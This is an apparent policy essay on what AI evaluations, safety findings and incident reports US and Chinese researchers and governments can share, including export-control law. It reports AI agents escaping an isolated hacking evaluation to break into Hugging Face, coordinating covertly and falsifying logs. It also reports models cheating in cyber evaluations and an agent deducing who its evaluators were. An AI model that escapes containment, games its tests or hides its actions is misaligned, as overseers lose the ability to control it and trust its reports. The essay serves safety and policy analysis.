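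For hazardous subjects, evaluators often publish proxy questions and withhold the real ones. WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, and was filtered to remove sensitive information before release. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its biological and chemical tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use capabilities, and private tests of high-risk capabilities. WMDP is in the public group, and a test on human pathogens is in the high-risk group. The report gives the names of the private tests and how the model compared overall, but not the questions. Proxy questions are also less informative, because a model that does well on them may or may not be able to help with the dangerous work that the filter removed.

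Two biological benchmarks from July 2026 show how finely an evaluation method can be divided into open and restricted parts. *BioDisclose* (2026), which measures how much hazardous detail a model discloses under pressure, provides for open release of the marking guide, the grading code and the aggregate results. Its prompt templates are released with redactions, and its example responses with placeholders for the operational details. The full materials stay restricted. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals, requires extra vetting for access to its highest-risk questions but has a public tracker of model performance. In both cases the results are the most open part and the raw questions are among the least open, which broadly matches the table.

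There is also pressure to disclose more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and argues that more detail would let a wider range of experts improve the methods. Outsiders who see only a score have to trust it, because they can't check whether the model cheated, as they often could with a transcript. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

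Yet transcripts are among the hardest parts to share. If the model succeeded, its transcript is a worked solution that a developer can train another model to imitate. Transcripts may also contain information about the evaluators. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an agent in a closed test environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and a timeline of some of its research. Before sharing such a transcript with a partner, someone would have to notice these details and remove them, which takes time.

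Even an aggregate score can show attackers which model to use. CAISI announced that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. Anyone looking for a hacking assistant could learn from the announcement which model to download, even though it didn't make any model more capable. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum asks evaluators in its guidelines not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models, except those that are already public.

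### Would withholding tests achieve anything?

One objection is that benchmarks spread no matter what their authors do. Chinese developers already use the public ones, and their researchers can write good tests of their own. RAND accepts that they would probably discover most of the same technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The lead is already short. AISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. This could be a reason to guard what remains of the lead, or a sign that guarding it achieves little. The objection is right about widely known prompting techniques, which an evaluator loses almost nothing by sharing.

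That argument is less convincing for tests that have stayed private. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, which included private ones, it performed like a model about eight months old. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on a public software benchmark and by 16 on PortBench, a private one that CAISI built. These differences don't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, because the two benchmarks test different skills, a company chooses which results to report, and CAISI works for a rival government, although it had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. Still, outsiders learned something from the private tests that they had not learned from the public ones.

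The more serious half of the objection is that other countries' models may go untested if evaluators don't share their tests abroad. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it reported no results for cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI could run the missing tests itself because anyone can download the model. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did not have to send any questions to China. Meta compared its model with Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, in the same way.

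This solution has a serious flaw, because foreign evaluators cannot test an unreleased or closed model unless the developer gives them access. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In an assessment dated 8 July, CAISI found that the model never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. By then nobody could recall the copies that people had downloaded. A developer who had run such a test before release could have tried to fix the problem. Withholding tests therefore does the most harm before release, when testing is most useful.

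An evaluator can limit that drawback without sharing the whole package. She can share the framework, the marking guide and a few harmless sample tasks, which are enough for a competent team to build its own version. She can also share a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests while withholding the test of how capable it is. After a model is released, she can privately tell the developer what kind of task got past the safeguards.

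The British researcher's choice may be easier than it first appeared. If the Chinese models her colleague wants to test are open-weight, she can download them, run her test in Britain and send him the scores. If they are unreleased, he would need either her questions or a secure joint test in which neither side sees the other's files.

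## Can interpretability and alignment findings strengthen a rival's models?

Interpretability and alignment findings can strengthen a rival's models in three ways. A discovery about how models work may suggest a better design, and the clearest example of this dates from 2022. A training method may make a model more useful as well as better behaved. A more dependable model is also easier to put into a weapon or a command system.

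### From induction heads to a new architecture

In March 2022 researchers at Anthropic, an American AI company, published a study of how language models pick up patterns from the text they are given. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structure would help people fix safety problems and anticipate new ones. The models were transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token (a word or piece of a word) with earlier ones and determine which of them matter.

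*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) described two attention components that work together to continue a repeated pattern. The first copies information about each token into the token after it. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find what followed the current token earlier in the text, and makes the model more likely to repeat it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the induction head raises the probability of "sat".

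Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They analysed 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they disabled an attention head. This gave them causal evidence for small models but mainly correlations for large ones, and they called their overall case "preliminary and indirect".

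Nine months later, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the idea to design an alternative to the transformer. Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of the text, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. But these models were worse at language than transformers, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

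The researchers gave small models two exercises. In the first, named after the induction head, a model reads a string of tokens containing a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. An attention model scored 100 percent, and two existing state space models scored 36 and 7 percent. In the second exercise, associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then has to give the number paired with "a". The attention model again scored 100 percent, and the state space models scored 86 and 78 percent.

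Fu and colleagues concluded that the state space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across a text. They built a layer called H3 to supply both. In simplified notation it computes

Q ⊙ D(S(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are three transformed versions of the input and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. S is a short memory of the last few tokens and D is a memory that can last for the whole text. In the recall exercise, the inner multiplication lets the 2 into long-term memory because the token before it was "a". The outer one releases it when "a" comes up again.

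H3 scored 100 and 99.8 percent on the exercises. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. On ordinary web text, H3's perplexity was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.9 and 24.0 for the two older designs. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, and hybrids could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

The interpretability finding was only partly responsible for these results. Work on associative recall goes back to 1969, and the induction-heads study mainly gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think that such simple exercises mattered for real language. The extra speed came from the state space design and from separate work on running it efficiently. The hybrid's success also depended heavily on its attention layers, since one of the older designs reached 19.8 with two of them.

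The exercises turned out to be too easy. A year later, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models for *Zoology* and found that H3 and similar designs still performed worse than attention. On average, poor recall explained 82 percent of the gap. The earlier exercises had tested one recall per text and used few distinct tokens, whereas real text requires many recalls from a large vocabulary. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version and used it to work out which changes would help, so recall tests continued to influence new designs.

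H3 is now outdated. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, it closed most of the gap between state space layers and attention in language modeling, but its short memory has a fixed length whatever the input. In Mamba, a later family of state space models, the memory updates depend on the input. According to *HiPPO Zoo* (2026), a similar recall ability emerges in Mamba without an explicit mechanism for it.

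RAND worries about this kind of spillover because it helps developers who are short of chips build and run systems more cheaply, without making those systems safer. However, RAND says it has happened only "in a few cases". If that is right, most interpretability findings have produced no known gain in capability, although a company that privately used a finding this way would have little reason to announce it.

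The H3 case also gives little reason to avoid working with Chinese colleagues in particular. Anthropic published its finding, and the people who built on it, mostly at Stanford, published their paper and code. Anthropic could have kept the finding from China only by not publishing it, which would have kept it from safety researchers everywhere. A reviewer in March 2022 would also have struggled to predict that an account of how models repeat phrases would help someone design a more efficient architecture.

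### Training from human feedback

Alignment training can strengthen a model more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters prefer answers that are correct and clear as well as polite and harmless, so training on their ratings also improves the model's performance. Bucknall and colleagues call this gain a "capability externality".

The method also works for whatever values the trainer chooses. RAND points out that a developer can use it to encourage support for freedom and equality or for Chinese Communist Party ideology. An army could likewise have its officers rate a model's responses and reward it for helping to select targets, while a civilian company might reward it for refusing.

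The basic method has been public for years, so another paper explaining it would help Chinese developers little. Unpublished details could help them much more, including the ratings themselves, the instructions to the raters, and the settings that stop a model from learning to flatter people instead of answering well. Getting these right takes money and time, but a developer who received them could use them almost at once.

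### Does a more reliable model make war more likely?

A safety finding can help an army even if it doesn't make a model more capable. RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which could let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". If AI becomes more robust and easier to control, people will use it for more sensitive civilian and military work. American officials once had a similar worry about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. RAND sees three dangers: China could become a stronger competitor, its forces could set off a crisis by deploying a system that is safer than before but still unreliable, or an accident could do damage beyond China's borders.

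Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reproduce a standard engineering scale for this kind of dependability in safety-critical systems. A system at the lowest level fails 1 to 10 percent of the times it has to act, and one at the highest fails at most once in 10,000. A method that cut a system's failure rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise the system one level. That might decide whether a navy could use it at all, even if its scores on knowledge and reasoning stayed the same.

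Khlaaf and West also give a reason to doubt that AI safety research provides much of this. They argue that "safety" in AI has come to mean making a model follow human intentions or limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. A safety engineer, by contrast, has to show that a particular system in a particular use keeps its failures below an agreed level. A paper on making chatbots refuse harmful requests leaves nearly all of that work undone. However, Khlaaf and West are criticising American policy and do not examine what Chinese engineers learn from safety papers.

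They also complain that talk of an arms race is pushing the United States to adopt military AI that does not meet established standards. If armies deploy unreliable systems anyway, RAND's argument is much weaker, because better safety methods would mostly prevent failures in systems that would be used regardless. The evidence about China is mixed. The complaints from PLA experts about unstable advice from DeepSeek suggest that unreliability holds back some uses, but the PLA has been buying tools built on the company's models.

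The usual reply to RAND, that a more reliable rival system is less likely to cause an accident, is true of each use, but the total number of accidents also depends on how often the system is used. Suppose an army uses a system 100 times a year and it fails dangerously 4 percent of the time, which makes four failures. If a shared method halves the failure rate, the army will have two failures at the same level of use, but six if it trusts the more reliable system enough to use it 300 times. In this example, sharing reduces accidents only if use less than doubles. Even if accidents fall, the rival may have gained a more effective weapon.

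### How closely do safety and capability go together?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety and capability overlap. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

The study used the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It combined each model's scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This single score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. The study then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score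 means a safer model.

| Type of safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Supervising models on questions that are hard for people to check | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Coping with altered or tricky text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Avoiding bias (three main tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
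| Resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around safeguards | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Ethical behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking weapons-related knowledge (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlate with each other at about 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability. The high figures for human preference fit the dual-use account of human feedback, since people largely reward what a more capable model does better. Chat models, however, were worse than untuned ones at judging how likely their answers were to be right, with an average error 11.5 percent higher.

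The choice of metric can greatly change the result. One common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of 0.20. The table omits interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks, so the study cannot show how often findings like the one behind H3 increase capability.

Later studies show a less consistent pattern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one popular bias test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and one version of that test, and they left that version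 out of their main bias results. So "safety" has no single correlation with capability, and a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions. One test asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation between scores on this test and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the safety score counted both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only how well the model recognised safe ones. The second correlation was 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models. The team describes its analysis as exploratory, but a drop that large is a reason for caution about any correlation based on a few models, including those of Ren and colleagues, who had only 26.

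More capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs of a similar pattern in several other benchmarks, where more capable agents were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. A rival's models may therefore become more dangerous in some respects as they improve, which strengthens the case for sharing work on those problems.

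### What the correlations leave open

A correlation across models does not show what would happen if someone shared one paper. The models differ in size, training data and much else, whereas a developer who reads the paper applies one method to one model. For example, large models may avoid misconceptions because they know more, but a method that made a particular model more truthful might add nothing to its knowledge. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the confidence measure that correlated at 0.96, which they say is misleading across models but may work well for comparing methods on a single model.

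A low correlation does not guarantee that sharing is harmless either. Jailbreak resistance does not rise with capability, yet a paper on jailbreak defences may have to describe the attacks in detail. To find out how much a method would help a rival, someone would have to test a model's capabilities before and after applying it, and know whether the rival already had something equally good.

The correlations are more useful for judging how much good sharing would do. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property rises with capability, later models will probably have more of it without special effort. A Chinese developer is then likely to get that property anyway as its models improve. Outside help could make the most difference on problems that stay the same or get worse with scale, such as jailbreaks and flattery.

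### Which findings leak most?

The ratings below are judgements based on the three ways in which findings can help a rival. They are not measurements.

| Kind of finding | Likely leakage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, including basic training from human feedback | Very low | The recipient can already read about them. |
| Explanations of one model's particular errors | Low | They may not apply to any other model. |
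| Ways to make a model refuse harmful requests or lose hazardous knowledge | Low | They restrict what a model will do, although the paper may also describe attacks. |
| Ways to make a model recognise when it is unsure or facing unusual inputs | Low for capability, medium for military use | Commanders can rely more on a system that warns them of likely errors. |
| General explanations of how models remember, recall or reason | Usually low, occasionally high | A few may suggest a cheaper design, and it is hard to predict which. |
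| Unpublished training recipes, ratings data and methods for supervising advanced models | High | A developer can use them directly to build a better model. |

Methods for supervising advanced models are in the last row of the table partly because Ren and colleagues found that many of them amount to ways of getting better answers to mathematics and other questions. Someone who judged them only by their purpose would probably put them much higher.

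General explanations are the hardest to decide about, and a lot depends on whether the researcher plans to publish. Suppose the British researcher's team discovers how models keep track of a long argument. If the paper is due out next month, sending her Chinese colleague a draft gives him little more than a few weeks' head start. If the team has decided not to publish because the discovery might help developers build stronger models, that is also a reason not to send it to him, and the naval laboratory at his university is another.

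## What does an incident report reveal?

A useful incident report has to describe something that failed, so it both warns people who have the same weakness and informs people who want to exploit it. Incident reports are also more urgent than evaluations or research findings, which can usually wait while someone decides whether to share them. If an AI agent has broken into one network, it may already be breaking into another, and a warning that arrives a month later is of little use in stopping it.

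### Which parts help a defender and which help an attacker

A full report covers what happened, which AI system was involved, why it behaved as it did, what weakness it exploited and how people fixed the problem. The entries below are judgements about an incident in which an AI agent breaks into a computer network.

| Part of the report | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| What happened: targets, times, damage and traces | Search for the same traces and judge whether the danger is over | Learn what the victim noticed and what it missed |
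| Which system | Restrict the same model, or ask its developer for help | Learn which model is good at break-ins |
| Cause | Check whether other developers train or test models in the same way | Usually little |
| Weakness used | Close it | Use it on anyone who has not closed it |
| Fix | Copy it | Work backwards from the repair to the weakness |

The description of the flaw is the most sensitive part of an incident report. Before a fix exists, an attacker can use the flaw at once, while a defender can often only disconnect the affected program. Once most people have installed the fix, the description does little harm.

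A case from May 2026 shows why it matters who learns of software flaws first. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were urgently fixing them. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch the flaws and planned to move on to smaller ones. A Chinese bank running the same software would have needed the same information, but a Chinese intelligence agency could have used it against any American bank that had not yet patched the flaws.

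The cause is usually much safer to share. If an agent broke out of a test because its training had rewarded it for finding shortcuts, other developers would want to know, since their own models may have learned the same habit. An attacker gains little from knowing the cause, because he can instruct a model to attack. The exception is when the cause is described in enough detail for someone to reproduce the behaviour on purpose.

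### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models and download one another's. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into it. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

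Most of the details came out on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, when OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents were taking part in an evaluation of hacking skills. They were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

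These facts are more useful to defenders than to attackers. A foreign government that read them would learn to look for many agents working together, and not to treat a clean log as proof that nothing had happened. Attackers could already have guessed that a large group of agents can cooperate on a break-in.

The identity of the system matters most for diplomacy. Someone who knows only that hundreds of programs have attacked a company may suspect a foreign intelligence service, but if they know the programs came from an American company's test, they can ask that company what else the programs reached. OpenAI came to its conclusion a week after the attack had ended, and even then it was only probable.

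METR judged that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys. This may be the most valuable finding for safety researchers in other countries. AISI has also found models cheating in its cyber evaluations, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to OpenAI. A Chinese laboratory that runs hacking tests has the same reason to check whether its agents can get out of the test environment. Warning it about this would reveal almost nothing about how to build a stronger model.

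The incident involved at least two kinds of weakness, one in the arrangements that should have kept the agents apart from each other and away from outside companies, and the other in Hugging Face's own defences. Both are safe to describe in general terms, and a general description is enough to prompt other laboratories to inspect their test environments. The exact steps are riskier to share, because they would help a thief steal from a company with the same setup as well as help the company protect itself.

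OpenAI's response also became public in stages. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Foreign governments can infer from the pause that the company took the matter seriously, but it doesn't help foreign network administrators work out what to change.

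### What another government needed on the first day

China had a direct interest in this incident even though the victim was an American company. Roughly 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast, from a consultancy on Chinese policy. Chinese developers who used the site would have wanted to know whether anyone had tampered with the files they were downloading.

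On 16 July, a Chinese official responsible for network security would have needed to know whether the attack was still going on, whether it had reached any other organisations, including Chinese ones, and whether a government had ordered it. He would also have needed to know what traces administrators should search for and whom he could call for more information. He would have needed to know how the agents got in only if Chinese organisations had the same weakness and could do something about it that day.

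Nobody could have answered all of these questions on the first day. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, so on 16 July American officials could honestly have reported little more than that an automated attack of unknown origin had hit a US company. Waiting to establish the cause would have delayed the warning by at least four days.

The delay would have been much more dangerous if the agents had broken into a Chinese company. Chinese officials might then have spent a week examining an attack from American systems while the US government had no explanation. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. In such a case, the first message would have to go out before anyone knew the cause and be corrected later.

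The company also knew about the incident before anyone else could. A government can only pass on what its developers tell it, and a developer that has just discovered its agents inside another firm's network may be reluctant to disclose this because of the legal risk and how customers and investors might react.

### How fusion changes the risk

Military-civil fusion matters less for messages between governments than for messages between researchers. When the US government sends a warning to the Chinese government, it should assume that the Chinese military can read it, whatever China's policy on civilian universities. Likewise, Chinese officials should assume that the Pentagon can read anything they send to the US government.

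Intelligence agencies are a particular worry on both sides. An agency that learns of an unpatched flaw can help fix it or keep it secret to use in its own hacking, and whoever reported the flaw has no good way to tell which. Agencies face that temptation with or without a fusion policy, but fusion increases the number of civilian organisations from which the state might obtain such a report.

China's intelligence service shows some sign of interest in AI accidents. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risk in September 2026, according to the Trivium China Podcast. The essay is weak evidence about where incident reports would go, since a security minister may write about a danger without receiving technical files about it. American intelligence officials presumably follow the subject too.

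The practical difference is larger for the British researcher. Suppose an agent escapes from her hacking test through a flaw in free testing software that her Chinese colleague also uses. He needs to know, since his agents could escape in the same way. If she emails him the details, the naval laboratory at his university might ask for them, and he would find it hard to refuse. She could instead tell the people who maintain the software, wait for the repair, and then urge him to install it immediately, though this would leave him exposed for a few more days. A determined reader could still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, but by then her colleague and everyone else who uses the software would have had a chance to install the repair.

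That option makes sense only if there is a repair to wait for. If the agent's behaviour came from its training, no software maintainer can fix it, and she would do better to tell him at once, in general terms.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration in Washington changed.

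The talks resumed under Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, emphasised a narrower goal, a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead.

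The promise to exchange warnings came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists it seventh. The two sides would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The AI passage in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), makes the same commitments in nearly the same words.

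The most visible difference is that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese ministry wrote "AI". Trump prefers the newer term, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The governments therefore agreed to a channel for incidents without agreeing on a name for the technology that might cause them. The two terms seem to refer to the same technology, so the disagreement probably does not change what the channel covers.

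Trump also set limits in public, telling reporters after the summit, "I'm not looking to open it up," because he believed the United States was leading by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The United States could send a warning about an accident without departing from that position, but not an account of how the model works.

Bessent explained the plan more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In prepared remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described a direct channel for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He said the dialogue would also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before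 release and for keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no start date and no details of how officials would handle the alerts.

The exchange on testing may be more sensitive than the warnings, because "best practices" could mean anything from general advice on organising a test to detailed elicitation methods.

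Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more against AI safety risks. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed.

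Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. However, neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it is hard to know what either thinks it has promised.

### What the governments have not defined

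The summit texts do not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would send. The specialists VOA interviewed gave quite different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

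The choice of trigger would have determined whether anyone sent a warning about Hugging Face. The break-in meets Triolo's trigger because the agents got into an American company's systems without permission, but it might not meet Chan's, since nothing comparable to a hospital shut down. A low threshold would produce many more messages, and officials who receive a warning every week may stop reading them carefully. With a high threshold, the first message might concern a disaster, and the people at each end would have had no practice exchanging warnings.

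Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply in the first notice, because in the early hours of an incident like the one in July, nobody may know whether it is an accident or an attack.

It is also unsettled which office would send and receive the warnings. Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and then employ technical staff for the purpose, perhaps at an existing AI safety institute. The first step conflicts with Trump's opposition to regulating the industry. Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks. China's science ministry, internet regulator and other agencies took part in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.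 This time the Treasury Secretary has been the most prominent American.

A second line of communication may complicate matters. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If an AI-controlled naval drone strayed across a boundary, officials would have to decide whether that was an AI incident, a military one or both. Sisson thinks news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders by either route.

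Neither government has announced any rule on what the recipient may do with a warning. The recipient could pass the contents to its armed forces, its own AI companies or the press. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Without such a rule, it would be sensible for a sender to include only information it could tolerate being used against it.

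### Would a government admit to an accident?

Governments might well withhold information from the channel when it is most needed. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously. But its handling of COVID-19 suggests that after a major security incident it would refuse to share what had happened, according to the summary of her Trivium China Podcast interview. Admitting an incident embarrasses a government, may reveal a weakness in its best systems, and invites demands for compensation or new restrictions. American officials would feel much of the same pressure, as would the companies they depend on for information.

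A comparison with one epidemic cannot settle the question, and it may mislead because the first victims of an outbreak are usually at home, where a government has some control over what people learn. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the first people to notice may be foreigners. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting an accident does a government 10 units of harm, while hiding it does none if nobody finds out but 40 if somebody does, because the victim will then suspect an attack. Hiding the accident is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. A government might reasonably expect the chance to be that low for an accident inside a sealed laboratory, but not for one that shuts down a hospital in another country.

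This suggests keeping the duty to notify narrow. It would cover incidents that have reached the other country's networks or probably will, but not anything that happens inside a laboratory. The message would give the time, the systems affected, whether the danger continues, what traces to look for and whom to contact. It would describe an unpatched weakness only if the recipient needed that information to protect itself. Governments would then mostly be promising to send warnings they already had some reason to send. The promise would still be useful, because agreeing on a form and a telephone number in advance saves hours during an incident.

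With a duty this narrow, other developers would learn nothing from a serious accident that stayed within one laboratory, although such accidents may be the best early warning of what a more capable model could do outside. Companies might publish some of these anyway, as OpenAI did with its technical report. A bilateral duty also leaves out third countries. VOA reported that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A message from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Australia.

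Past experience modestly supports starting small. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent forum informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, cover a narrow subject and benefit both sides in practical ways. The Geneva channel illustrates the risk of not meeting regularly. The maritime talks are a less certain guide to emergencies, because officials may have only minutes to discuss an AI incident, while a scheduled forum has hours to discuss a collision.

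The recipient might doubt even a prompt and honest warning, because a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the same channel to call it an accident. The recipient would want evidence, most obviously the agents' logs, but those may expose the model's methods and the weakness it used, which the sender most wants to keep secret. In July the agents also tried to falsify logs, so the records might have been unreliable even if OpenAI had handed them all over. A first warning may therefore do little more than delay retaliation while both sides investigate.

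## What may a researcher share under US law?

Under American law, a researcher may send a published safety paper to almost anyone, including a colleague at a Chinese university that works for the navy. She may need a licence to share private tests, code or transcripts, depending on what they contain, who receives them and what the recipient will do with them.

US export controls require permission to transfer listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data.

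A researcher can work through four questions in order:

1. Is the information already public, or does it come from research whose authors intend to publish it and are free to?
2. If not, does it appear on the ITAR list of military items or the Commerce list of dual-use ones?
3. Who will receive it, in which country, and with what citizenship?
4. What will the recipient use it for?

If the answer to the first question is yes, she can usually stop there, even if the recipient is on the Entity List. If her material is private, she has to answer the remaining questions, because material on neither list may still need a licence for certain recipients and uses. The British researcher has to ask the same questions about any part of her test that came from an American partner, since the EAR still apply to American software and technology abroad.

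### Published and fundamental research

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations exempts published software and technology, with a few exceptions, mainly for encryption. "Published" means available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. The exemption also covers manuscripts intended for publication, so researchers can send these drafts to foreign co-authors and reviewers.

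Section 734.8, the fundamental research exclusion, covers results that nobody has written up yet. They must come from research in science, engineering or mathematics, and the researchers must intend to publish them and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a paper before publication to protect its patents and any confidential information it supplied. If the sponsor can forbid publication for other reasons, the exclusion no longer applies. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so if a company lends a university team a confidential model to study, the team may be free to share its findings but not the model.

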